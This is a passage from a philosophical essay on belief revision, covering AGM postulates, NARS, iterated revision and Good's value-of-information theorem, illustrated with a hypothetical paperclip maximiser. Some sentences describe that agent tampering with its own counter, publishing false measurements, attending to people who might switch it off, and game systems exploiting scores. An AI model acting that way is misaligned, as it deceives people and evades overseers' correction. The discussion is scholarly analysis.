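| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together |
| Vacuity | If not-p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
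| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent does not end up with a contradiction unless the new sentence is one |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference |

Vacuity implies Preservation, the rule that gets into trouble over the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie.

### Which belief about the swan should go

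Gärdenfors illustrated the central problem with an example about a swan. Suppose someone believes that the bird in front of her is a swan, that it comes from Europe and that all European swans are white. She therefore believes it is white. Then the light improves and she sees it is black.

By the Levi identity, she must give up "the bird is white" before she can add that it is black. But "the bird is white" follows from her other three beliefs, so she must also give up at least one of them, and any one is enough. She can decide that the bird is not a swan, that it is not European, or that some European swans are not white. Each choice leaves her consistent and satisfies all six postulates, so logic does not determine which of the three beliefs is false.

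AGM's main method, partial meet contraction, requires a choice but doesn't specify how to make it. The agent considers every way of giving up as little as possible, selects the best of these, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected options preserve. Suppose that the swan-watcher's three beliefs are the only ones she holds independently, and that she is unsure whether to give up the one about the bird's origin or the generalisation. She then keeps the belief that the bird is a swan and suspends judgement on the other two. If she can't rank the options at all, she suspends judgement on all three.

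Gärdenfors proposed basing the ranking on epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. An agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. He thought that laws of nature should usually be more entrenched than single facts because they explain more. The swan-watcher would then keep the generalisation and conclude that the bird is not European. This is sensible, since black swans come from Australia and people keep them in European parks. But if she had watched this one hatch from a wild nest in Denmark, she ought to drop the generalisation, and the theory allows that ranking too.

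It does restrict the form that a ranking can take. If p implies q, for example, q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and consistently keep p. When the agent gives up p, the ranking determines which other beliefs she keeps. She keeps q if she holds "p or q" more firmly than p. The swan-watcher may hold "the bird is white or it is a swan" more firmly than "the bird is white" because she has seen its long neck, which is a reason to believe the disjunction whatever the bird's colour. If she then gives up the belief that the bird is white, she still believes that it is a swan.

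A converse theorem shows that an agent who satisfies the six postulates and two more about conjunctions revises exactly as if she had ranked her beliefs in this way. The theorem does not specify what the ranking measures. It could be evidence or explanatory power, but an agent who protected flattering beliefs wherever logic allowed could satisfy the postulates just as well.

A belief set also leaves out the reasons for beliefs, which Doyle's program records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe has separate grounds for the two beliefs, but Bob expects her to vote for the subsidy only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her to vote against.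 Their belief sets were the same beforehand, so in AGM the difference has to come from different rankings.

Leaving out reasons also leads to a well-known counterexample. AGM's Recovery postulate for contraction requires that an agent who gives up p and then simply adds it back regains all her old beliefs. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, even though her only source for them was the novel. This happens because AGM requires her to give up as little as possible. When she dropped "Cleopatra had a child", she was allowed to keep "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", so learning that Cleopatra had a child leads her to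 believe in the son again.

Doyle's program avoids this mistake. The node for the son depends on the assumption that the book is factual, and that assumption stays out whatever the program later learns about Cleopatra's children. The example is a weaker objection to AGM's account of revision than to its account of contraction. In a revision by p, the leftover conditionals all begin "if not-p", so once the agent accepts p, it can't use them to recover the beliefs it gave up.

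### Revising more than once

AGM describes a single revision. It gives the swan-watcher a new belief set but does not determine her new ranking, which leaves open how she should handle the next surprise. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates to fill this gap. They are easiest to understand if we imagine that the agent ranks possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. Learning p may move the situations in which p is true up the ranking, but it must not change the order among those situations or among the situations in which p is false.

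One of the four postulates covers an agent who first learns p and then learns something incompatible with it, q. She should end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had learned only q:

If q implies not-p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q

Lin discusses Stalnaker's counterexample to the postulate. Someone flips a coin in each of two rooms, and two witnesses report that both landed heads. Then two more reliable witnesses, speaking at the same moment, report that both landed tails. Finally, the most reliable witness says that the first coin landed heads. Any sensible person would still believe that the second coin landed tails. But the last report contradicts the pair of reports before it, so the postulate requires the agent to revise her beliefs as if she had never heard that pair, and she goes back to believing that the second coin landed heads.

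Defenders of the postulate can reply that the example misdescribes what the agent learns. She learns only that a witness said the coin landed tails, and the statements "Carla said tails" and "Elmer said heads" do not contradict each other. Lin objects that, by the same reasoning, the agent might learn only that Carla uttered certain words. New information would then hardly ever contradict earlier information, and there would be little point in a theory of what to do when it does.

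### NARS and the weight of evidence

Neither Doyle's labels nor AGM's belief sets record how much evidence there is for a belief. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, does. Pei Wang designed it as a route to general intelligence, on the principle that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or memory. It attaches two numbers to each belief, which *NARS as an AGI* defines as follows:

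frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence, w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, and k is a constant that stands for a fixed amount of future evidence. Suppose k is 1 and the system has seen nine European swans, all white. Its belief that European swans are white has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 9/10. One black European swan on its own would give the same statement a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 1/2. The revision rule pools the two bodies of evidence into nine positive cases out of ten, so the frequency becomes 0.9 and the confidence becomes 10/11, or about 0.91.

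A single black swan therefore doesn't force NARS to choose a belief to drop. The drawback is that the system never quite believes that all European swans are white, a claim that one black swan would refute. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of notes on NARS, also specifies that the rule applies only to distinct bodies of evidence. If two reports came from the same sighting, pooling them would count the bird twice.

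Wang (2011) argues that any system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief, because one number does not contain enough information to revise the belief. A coin that has landed heads once in two tosses and one that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 both have a frequency of 0.5. One more head raises the first to about 0.67 and barely affects the second. A Bayesian can reply that she also has credences about how biased each coin might be, and that updating these by Bayes' rule changes her estimate more for the first coin than for the second.

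NARS tolerates contradictions for longer than AGM does. *The self-organization of beliefs*, a chapter on the design, explains that NARS may hold the same statement with different values, derived from different parts of its experience, until the two meet during a task. Whether they meet depends on each belief's priority, which reflects how useful it has been and how relevant it is now. NARS also forgets low-priority beliefs. Unlike Doyle's program, it has goals. These affect which conflicts it discovers but not the arithmetic it uses to resolve them.

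Pooling also makes old beliefs slow to change. As *The self-organization of beliefs* notes, a system can neutralise a belief by adding an equal amount of evidence against it, but the larger total makes later revisions harder. If a gauge gives 1,000 correct readings and then jams, a system that only pools evidence would need 1,000 wrong readings to lower the frequency of "the gauge is right" to one half. Such slow revision is reasonable if the gauge was always unreliable and the system had been lucky, but not if the gauge was reliable until it recently broke.

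### Where truth comes in

In NARS, a statement's "truth-value" summarizes evidence in two numbers, frequency and confidence. Wang, in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, defines it relative to the system's own experience, and the chapter on beliefs says the ultimate aim is to connect goals to actions efficiently, not to produce a "true description" of the world. If all the system's evidence about the wind came from a jammed gauge, "there is no wind" would have a frequency of 1 and a confidence that rose with every reading. Wang could fairly answer that every system has only its experience to go on. But a system can also seek further experience, and neither number records that every reading came from the same broken instrument.

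AGM has a similar gap in its Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept whatever sentence arrives. If the engineer is lying about the gauge, an AGM agent believes her, and so does a truth maintenance system that treats her claim as a premise. Logicians have proposed several ways to relax the postulate, including credibility-limited revision, in which the agent accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible ones, and Makinson's screened revision, in which the agent rejects anything that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. Both methods keep out some lies, but someone has to choose the credible sentences and the core. If the core contains a mistake, the agent also rejects true sentences that conflict with it, much as the referee who was certain of bribery could learn nothing from honest linesmen.

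Darwiche and Pearl's defence suggests another remedy, which is to count only "the engineer said that the gauge has jammed" as the new information. This is true even if she is lying, so requiring the system to accept it does no harm. But the system must still do the hard part, which is to decide whether to believe her, using what it already believes about engineers.

Even when all the information is true, AGM's conditions do not guarantee progress towards the truth. Lin compares ways of finding out whether all ravens are black. A sceptic never concludes that they are, however many black ones she sees. A counter-inductive reasoner concludes after 50 black ravens that some raven is not black, and reverses this after 100. Lin points out that AGM allows both. If all ravens are black, the sceptic never reaches the truth. If the 101st is white, the counter-inductive reasoner abandons a true belief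 at the 100th raven and recovers it one bird later. Formal learning theorists judge a policy by whether it finds the truth and keeps it, which AGM does not consider. They reject both policies because it is better to believe that all ravens are black after seeing 100 black ones, and to drop the belief if a white one appears.

Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, proved when repeated revision with true information does lead to the truth. In their example, a pollster called Charles thinks it most plausible that Mary will vote Democrat, less plausible that she won't vote, and least plausible that she will vote Republican. In fact she will vote Republican. Someone tells him, truly, that she won't vote Democrat, and he can respond in three ways:

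- In an update, he treats the source as infallible and discards the Democrat possibility for good.
- In a radical upgrade, he trusts the source strongly. He moves both remaining possibilities above the Democrat one, so his ranking becomes no vote, Republican, Democrat.
- In a conservative upgrade, he barely believes the source. He moves only the most plausible remaining possibility to the top, so his ranking becomes no vote, Democrat, Republican.

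Charles now believes in all three cases that Mary won't vote, but the cases can differ as more messages arrive. Baltag and Smets proved that if there are finitely many possibilities and Charles receives a series of true messages that together settle every question, updates or radical upgrades will lead him to the full truth after finitely many steps. From then on he believes every truth his language can express, and nothing false. If he uses radical upgrades, he may never know that he has reached this point, because he can't rule out that another message will change his mind.

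Conservative upgrades carry no such guarantee. Suppose that Charles keeps hearing a rumour that either Mary will vote Republican or he is wrong about whether she will vote Democrat. The rumour is true every time. While he expects her to vote Democrat, it amounts to "she won't vote Democrat", and a conservative upgrade leads him to believe that she won't vote at all. The rumour then amounts to "she will vote", so he promotes the most plausible possibility in which she votes, which is Democrat. He alternates between these two beliefs forever and never comes to believe that she will vote Republican, although the first two messages together prove it. With radical upgrades he would have been right after the second message, because the first would already have put Republican above Democrat.

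Radical and conservative upgrades both satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. So an agent can meet every condition of rationality discussed so far, receive only true information, and still never reach the truth. This gives some support to the idea that good revision has to aim at truth, but a programmer can give Charles the better policy he needs without making him care about anything. Radical upgrades are not always better, because the theorem assumes that every message is true. An agent who gets many false messages may do better with a policy that gives each one less weight.

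### Levi on the goals of inquiry

Levi thought that logic could not settle which belief to give up, because the answer depends on what the inquirer is trying to achieve. Olsson explains in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006) that Levi treated a change of belief as a decision, and held that the principles of rational choice are the same in science as in practical life and only the goals differ. Scientific inquirers try to avoid error and gain valuable information. A theory's informational value includes its simplicity, logical strength and explanatory power.

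Levi's theory supports the premise that belief revision requires caring about truth less strongly than it appears to, because avoiding error does little to determine which belief should go. Levi followed Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that people have no real doubt about what they fully believe. Before she sees its colour, the swan-watcher is certain that the bird is a swan, that it is European and that all European swans are white. If her aim were to end up with the complete truth, she could never justify giving up any of these beliefs, since she is certain that each is true and might not get it back. Levi rejected this aim, which he called messianic realism, because it would make every belief permanent. He argued that inquirers should avoid error only in the next step they take. Giving up a belief cannot add a false one, so she risks no error in that step whichever belief she drops,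 and she should choose according to the information she would lose.

Philosophers disagree about whether absolute truth has a role here. According to Olsson, André Fuhrmann argues that it does, because it gives inquirers a reason to change their theoretical preferences. An agent that is less than certain of its beliefs can also use truth as a guide, by dropping the belief most likely to be false. That may well be the generalisation, since it covers thousands of birds and a single exception would refute it. But the generalisation is also the most informative of the three beliefs, so an agent that cared only about avoiding error might give it up when a scientist would want to keep it.

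Levi also changed his theory after Olsson objected that someone who has accepted a contradiction cannot reason her way out of it. Such a person would have to weigh her options by her current beliefs, which no longer distinguish what is possible from what is not. Levi came to hold that an inquirer escapes from a contradiction by routine rather than deliberation, and a truth maintenance system can have routines. Levi's inquirer can still deliberate about other changes, such as dropping a belief to give a rival theory a fair hearing, and she needs goals for those.

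### What the designer has to supply

In a harbour system, the designer can decide by hand that the camera outranks the gauge. A general intelligence will form beliefs about subjects its designer never thought of, so it needs a rule for generating rankings. One possible rule protects a belief in proportion to how many others depend on it. This keeps revisions small, but it gives the most protection to errors that many other beliefs depend on. Another rule ranks beliefs by how useful they have been, as NARS partly does, but it doesn't protect truths that have not yet been useful. A third ranks beliefs by how often their sources have been right. This rule is the most sensitive to truth, but the system can apply it only if it can check its sources independently.

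Haugeland's objection that stored sentences are not a program's own beliefs would apply however good the ranking was.

A more practical limitation is that Doyle's program and the AGM agent only respond to information they receive. When the gauge and the camera disagree, it usually makes sense to send someone to the end of the pier before deciding which is wrong. A better ranking would improve the system's guess, but it wouldn't lead the system to have someone check. To do that, it needs either a reason to consider the answer worth the effort or instructions from its designer about when to check.

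## A paperclip maximiser and the value of information

Someone who wants to know whether boats can leave the harbour has a reason to walk to the end of the pier when the gauge and the camera give conflicting readings. That reason comes from a goal, which need not have anything to do with truth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example of such a goal is making as many paperclips as possible. A highly capable agent with only this goal would have no curiosity and would not value being right for its own sake. If it still has good reason to keep its beliefs accurate, then much belief revision requires only an instrumental interest in truth.

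### Why free evidence is worth having

Suppose the agent has enough wire for one production run and can use one of two machines. The safe machine always makes 50 clips. The risky machine makes 100 if it works and none if it doesn't, and the agent's credence that it works is 0.6. The risky machine's expected yield is 0.6 × 100 = 60 clips, so the agent chooses it.

Now someone offers the agent a free test that always shows correctly whether the risky machine works. The result is good with probability 0.6, and the agent then makes 100 clips. The result is bad with probability 0.4, and the agent then switches to the safe machine and makes 50. Its expected yield with the test is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 clips, so the test is worth 20 clips.

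The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence could change the agent's choice. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a paperclip maximiser, value is the number of clips. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage had proved another version in 1954.

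In the proof, a stands for an act, s for a state of the world and e for a possible result of the observation. U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. An agent that chooses now can expect

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

An agent that looks first will learn some result e, conditionalize on it and choose the best act by its new credences. Before it looks, it can expect

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)

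Since P(e) × P(s | e) = P(s & e), both formulas can use the same quantity, g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s & e) U(a, s). This is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is e. The comparison then becomes:

- choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)
- looking first: Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e)

Let a* be the best act for an agent that chooses now. For each result e, the largest g(a, e) is at least as large as g(a*, e). Summing over all results shows that looking first is worth at least as much as doing a* straight away. It is worth more if some other act would be better than a* after at least one possible result.

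For the two machines, g takes these values:

| | Test shows it works | Test shows it is broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky machine | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 60 |
| Safe machine | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 50 |
| Best in each column | 60 | 20 | 80 |

An agent that chooses now must pick a whole row, but one that looks first can take the largest number in each column. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each American state. The government can't do worse than with a single national regime, because it could still choose the same one everywhere.

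The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise the expected yield to 75 clips. In 36 cases out of 100 it would rightly send the agent to the safe machine, gaining 50 clips, and in 6 it would wrongly send it there, losing 50. The agent will sometimes regret having looked, because Good's theorem concerns only what it can expect beforehand. A test that is right 55 per cent of the time would be worthless. Even after a bad result, the agent's credence that the risky machine works would be about 0.55, and it would choose that machine anyway. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's theorem to uncertain evidence of the kind Jeffrey's rule handles.

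Together with a goal, then, Bayes' rule often does determine whether to look.

### When an agent should not look

Good's theorem covers only evidence that is free, and most evidence isn't. If the perfect test used up enough wire for 25 clips, the agent should refuse it, because the test is worth only 20. Gathering evidence also takes time. Neth remarks in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. In the harbour, sending someone down the pier makes sense if the expected gain from a better decision outweighs the time and effort of the walk. Estimating that gain takes effort too, so a limited agent has to guess at some point.

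The theorem also assumes that observing something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. Observing something can also change what other people do. A buyer might pay well for an untested machine but refuse to buy it after hearing that the seller has tested it and still wants to sell.

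Some decision theories recommend refusing free evidence even when looking has no such effects. Skyrms gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, restated here with clips instead of dollars. A closed box contains a million clips if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An open box contains 1,000 clips, and the agent may take both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, so it favours taking only the closed box. Now suppose the predictor offers to let the agent look inside the closed box first, and is usually right even about agents who accept. Whatever the agent saw, it would then take both boxes, since that would add 1,000 clips. But taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so an agent following evidential decision theory would refuse to look. Good's proof relies on Savage's decision theory, in which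 the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

Another assumption is that the agent is certain it will conditionalize. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better to choose without experimenting. Neth argues that nobody should be completely certain of updating correctly, since any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction.

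An example adapted from Neth shows that an agent's small doubts about how it will update can matter. The agent can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased in either direction. Whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. A small bet wins or loses 1 clip, and a reckless bet wins 2 or loses 10. If the agent sees the first toss and conditionalizes, it will make the small bet on the same side, which gains 1/3 of a clip on average. If it overreacts and becomes 95 per cent confident, it will make the reckless bet, which by its present credences loses 2 clips on average. If it never sees the first toss, its expected gain is zero. So it should refuse to look if it thinks the chance of overreacting is more than 1/7, even if it would have updated perfectly. For similar reasons, it may be wise to avoid a manipulative person who says only true things. But overreacting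 loses clips, so a paperclip maximiser also has a reason to correct the way it updates.

Ahmed and Salow describe a more surprising failure. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can tell its position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes more confident that the number is even, although it is odd. Wherever the hand points, looking makes her more confident of the wrong answer. If a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, looking will always lead her to buy the losing one. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know exactly what evidence she has received. Good assumed that the possible results of an observation exclude one another, but hers overlap. A machine may be less vulnerable, since it could record its camera's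 exact output and update on that.

Agents with other attitudes to risk or uncertainty can also have reason to avoid free evidence. Ahmed and Salow discuss agents that dislike variation in their results. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7". An agent that has precise credences and maximises the expected number of clips avoids both problems.

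### Why a paperclip maximiser should conditionalize

Good's proof assumes conditionalization, but it also provides a reason for it. After a result e, an agent with the credences P(s | e) would choose the act with the largest g(a, e). If the agent updated in some other way, its choices would be no better by the credences it has now, before the result, and might be worse.

A better-known argument, from David Lewis and Paul Teller, is the diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that is certain to lose money. *Dutch Book Arguments*, William Talbott's supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a worked example that is easy to adapt to paperclips. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.2 that steelworkers will strike, and 0.5 that the price of wire will rise if they do. Conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 in a price rise once the agent learns of a strike,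 but it would move to 0.6. The agent considers a bet fair if the bet's price equals its credence times the payout, and it accepts fair bets.

A bookmaker who knows all this makes two bets with the agent before the news arrives. For 2 clips, he sells it a bet that pays 10 if there is a strike. For 50 clips, he buys from it a bet that pays 100 if the price rises, but this bet is called off if there is no strike. If the steelworkers strike, he charges the agent 60 clips for a new bet that pays 100 if the price rises.

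| | Bet on the strike | Price bet the agent sold | Price bet the agent bought | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | −2 | 0 | none | −2 |
| Strike, price rises | +8 | −50 | +40 | −2 |
| Strike, price does not rise | +8 | +50 | −60 | −2 |

If there is a strike, the agent pays 60 clips to buy back the bet it sold for 50, so it loses 10 on the two price bets whatever the price does. The bet on the strike spreads this loss so the agent loses 2 clips in every case. If the agent would instead move to a credence of 0.4, the bookmaker can reverse the two price bets and leave the bet on the strike as it is.

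The argument has well-known limits. A separate Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books points out that an agent can refuse to bet, and that the same credences that expose it to a sure loss would give it a sure gain if the bets were reversed. The bookmaker also has to know in advance how the agent will update. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani adds that Dutch books seem to support principles they shouldn't, such as Reflection, which requires agents to defer now to the credences they expect to have later. That is bad advice for someone who expects to overreact. The argument for Reflection fails on her account of what Dutch books show, but she leaves open whether there is a Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

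A Dutch book of this kind also tests only whether an agent keeps to its earlier conditional credences, which may be badly wrong. The referee who was certain that the linesmen had taken bribes conditionalized perfectly. No bookmaker could exploit that referee in this way, but a bookmaker who trusted the linesmen could make plenty of money by betting with the referee on offside. A paperclip maximiser should therefore want its conditional credences to be accurate as well as consistent with each other.

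### Intelligence without a love of truth

Good's proof does not depend on what U measures, so the theorem applies to an agent that wants paperclips as much as to one that wants to cure malaria. This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports it by imagining that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out which policies would produce the most clips without finding the problem especially puzzling, and an agent that wanted clips for their own sake could do the same calculations.

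Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the point to truth in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their view, agents don't come to value truth just by being intelligent enough to understand it.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that an agent without curiosity would study paperclips closely but neglect electromagnetism, and so fall behind more curious rivals. He replies that anyone who says this is proposing a better plan for making paperclips, and a sufficiently capable agent would see that the plan is better. This reply works if the agent can estimate the benefits of research at least as well as its critics. But the benefits of basic research are hard to predict, and working them out takes time. A limited agent might do better with a built-in taste for investigating surprises, as people perhaps do. Curiosity would then be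 a useful shortcut, but not a requirement for intelligence.

The thesis has exceptions. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be unintelligent won't stay intelligent for long. Goals about the agent's own beliefs or observations cause a related problem. An agent that wants to believe there are many paperclips has no reason to count them carefully, and one that wants only a high reading on its counter may tamper with the counter.

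If a capable agent wants paperclips in the world, however, false beliefs are likely to hinder it. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, from the same supplement, argues that it is hard to make a smart AI go on believing a falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. Developers might instil this belief in a weak system by training it only on what flat-earthers write. But the Earth's shape affects how ships disappear over the horizon, and Eratosthenes calculated its circumference from shadows more than 2,000 years ago. To protect the false belief, developers would have to keep the system from learning about shadows and trigonometry, which would make it much less useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a scientist who somehow forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover this. They allow that a civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could probably build a good predictor with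 this one false belief, but not with anything like today's methods.

The argument is strongest for falsehoods with many observable consequences. A false date of birth for a medieval clerk conflicts with almost nothing, so a system could keep it indefinitely without making worse predictions. Researchers have begun training false beliefs into language models to study how well the argument holds for current systems.

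The paperclip goal also gives the agent less reason to remove a conflict by a trick, as a bookkeeper might by entering a discrepancy under "sundries". Dismissing a real fault as noise doesn't help the agent make paperclips. If the conflict matters to production, the agent has a reason to find the actual cause, and its designer doesn't need to list the tricks it must avoid. Wanting something in the world can therefore play part of the role that Haugeland gave to caring about truth.

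### Understanding a value without adopting it

Some philosophers doubt that intelligence and goals are fully independent. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers two versions of this objection. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. It might then recognise that making paperclips is not worth a lifetime's effort.

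Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner there is. It could write excellent ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no motive to change it, because doing so would normally lead to fewer clips. People sometimes revise their deepest aims, but Dung compares a machine's final goal to the drive to breathe, which people don't reason themselves out of. Today's training methods also give some support to separating goals from abilities, because developers can train a system to be very good at maximising almost any score, including a badly designed one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have kept going round in circles because that earned points.

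Olle Häggström has suggested another route from intelligence to morality. Suppose that there are knowable moral truths and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. A superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it would apparently have to be moral. Dung answers that the second supposition concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the supposition implies only that it never made a sincere moral judgement, not that it will stop.

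The same reply can be made to Haugeland and Smith. They could define belief or judgement so that only a system that cares about truth can have beliefs or make judgements. A paperclip maximiser would then have no beliefs, but it would still test its machines and switch when a test went badly. Dung says that critics would have to show that certain abilities depend on certain final goals to refute orthogonality. Anyone who thinks that good revision requires a final interest in truth would likewise have to show that the ability depends on that goal. Dung regards it as an open question whether developers can train the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence with any goal they like.

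### Evidence about things that don't matter

Suppose the agent's security camera shows a passer-by with a red umbrella. The colour has no bearing on paperclips. Most people would say the agent now has a reason to believe the umbrella is red, and would be mistaken to believe it is green. Thomas Kelly used cases like this in 2003 to argue against epistemic instrumentalism, the view that agents have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so serves their aims. If evidence gives an agent reasons for belief even when the agent has nothing to gain, those reasons don't come from its aims.

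One reply is that such cases are rarer than they look. In *Normativity in cases of epistemic indifference* (2025), Basil Müller and Rodrigo Díaz tested Kelly's objection by asking people about cases like his. Participants mostly agreed with him about what the characters ought to believe, but a significant number found it hard to accept that the belief would serve none of the characters' aims. The passer-by might turn out to be a thief, and the police might ask about the umbrella. Kornblith, in *Epistemic Normativity*, argues that epistemic norms can rest on desires and still apply to everyone, because whatever people want, they need reliable ways of forming beliefs to work out how to get it. It would also be inefficient for an agent to use one method of interpreting its camera images for useful facts and another for useless ones.

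These replies explain why an agent with practical goals would usually form an accurate belief about the umbrella. They don't explain why believing in a green umbrella would still be a mistake if it never hindered those goals, and Kelly seems to be right about that. But his objection is about where evidence gets its authority, while the argument against machine intelligence is about what machines can do. A paperclip maximiser can have accurate beliefs about umbrellas without any explanation of why it ought to. Kelly's cases do show when its goal stops giving it a reason to seek accurate beliefs. If evidence is irrelevant to every choice, Good's theorem implies that the agent may take it in, but not that it has a reason to. If storage is scarce, the agent will do better to ignore the umbrella.

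### Useful falsehoods

Stephen Stich asked in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) why anyone should want true beliefs instead of useful ones. In *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), Wrenn recounts Stich's example of Harry, whose plane leaves at 7:45 and will crash. Harry will catch the plane and die if he correctly believes that it leaves at 7:45, but he will miss it and live if he believes that it leaves at 8:45.

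More generally, Stich pointed out that whether a belief is true depends on how one assigns contents to brain states, which can be done in more than one way. One alternative could match the usual assignment except that it swaps the two departure times. Call a belief "true*" if it is true under that assignment. Harry would be slightly better off with true* beliefs than with true ones, and Stich thought that people who prefer truth owe some argument for preferring it to all such alternatives. Loewer rejects Stich's conclusion, but notes that if it were right, people should presumably replace the pursuit of truth with the pursuit of whatever does make beliefs valuable.

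Wrenn replies that truth could still be useful even if there were better options, just as a moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are faster ones. But Wrenn also defends a more radical conclusion than Stich's, that truth has no instrumental value at all. If the sturdy hammers in a shop all happen to be blue, blue hammers drive nails well, but their colour does not help. Wrenn thinks truth is like the colour, in that useful beliefs are often true but some other property explains their success. Even if this is correct, it makes little difference to a paperclip maximiser, which could still seek true beliefs as a way of getting useful ones, just as someone who needs a sturdy hammer and can recognise only the colour should choose a blue one.

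Harry's case is also a weaker objection than it seems, because he could not use it to decide what to believe. To know that a false belief about the departure time would save him, he would have to know that the plane will crash, and then he could stay at home. An agent cannot adopt "believe whatever will turn out well" as its general method for forming beliefs unless it already knows what will turn out well.

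This reply fails when beliefs affect the outcome other than by guiding the agent's choices. A nervous climber may jump further if she is sure that she can clear the gap. A machine may face a similar problem if others can read its internal states, as researchers already do to some extent with probes. If a wire merchant charged more whenever he detected that the agent was confident in its machines, the agent would save money by being less confident than its evidence warranted. It would have to weigh the saving against the harm from the bad decisions that followed, and could not rule out in advance that the saving would be greater.

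### How far the goal reaches

How much a paperclip maximiser has reason to learn depends on its plans. If it has one reel of wire and one afternoon, it needs to know about two machines and little else. A maximiser that intends to mine asteroids might have reason to spend years studying an unexplained discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, since a mistake about gravity could send its ships off course. It would also need to understand economics and the people who might want to switch it off. An ambitious enough maximiser would investigate most of what human scientists investigate, and would abandon a theory it had long relied on if keeping it reduced clip production too much.

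A paperclip maximiser's interest in truth is still narrower than a scientist's. It would not give up a single paperclip to learn a manuscript's date unless the date could affect production. It would also care whether other people were right only when that was useful to it, so it would publish false measurements if doing so increased its output.

Good's theorem doesn't cover discoveries that nobody has imagined, because it applies only to an agent that can already list the possible states of the world and the possible results of looking. An astronomer in 1860 could estimate the value of searching for another planet near Mercury, but could hardly have assigned a value to finding general relativity. A paperclip maximiser would be in the same position. The best it could do is notice that investigating unexplained failures has often led to useful discoveries, and set aside some resources for more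 investigations.

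## An agent that wants only accurate beliefs

An agent whose only final interest is truth would give up all its paperclips to learn the date of a manuscript. If belief revision requires caring about truth, this agent should be very good at it. It usually would be, but in some situations it has a reason to disbelieve what it can plainly see.

### How to score a credence

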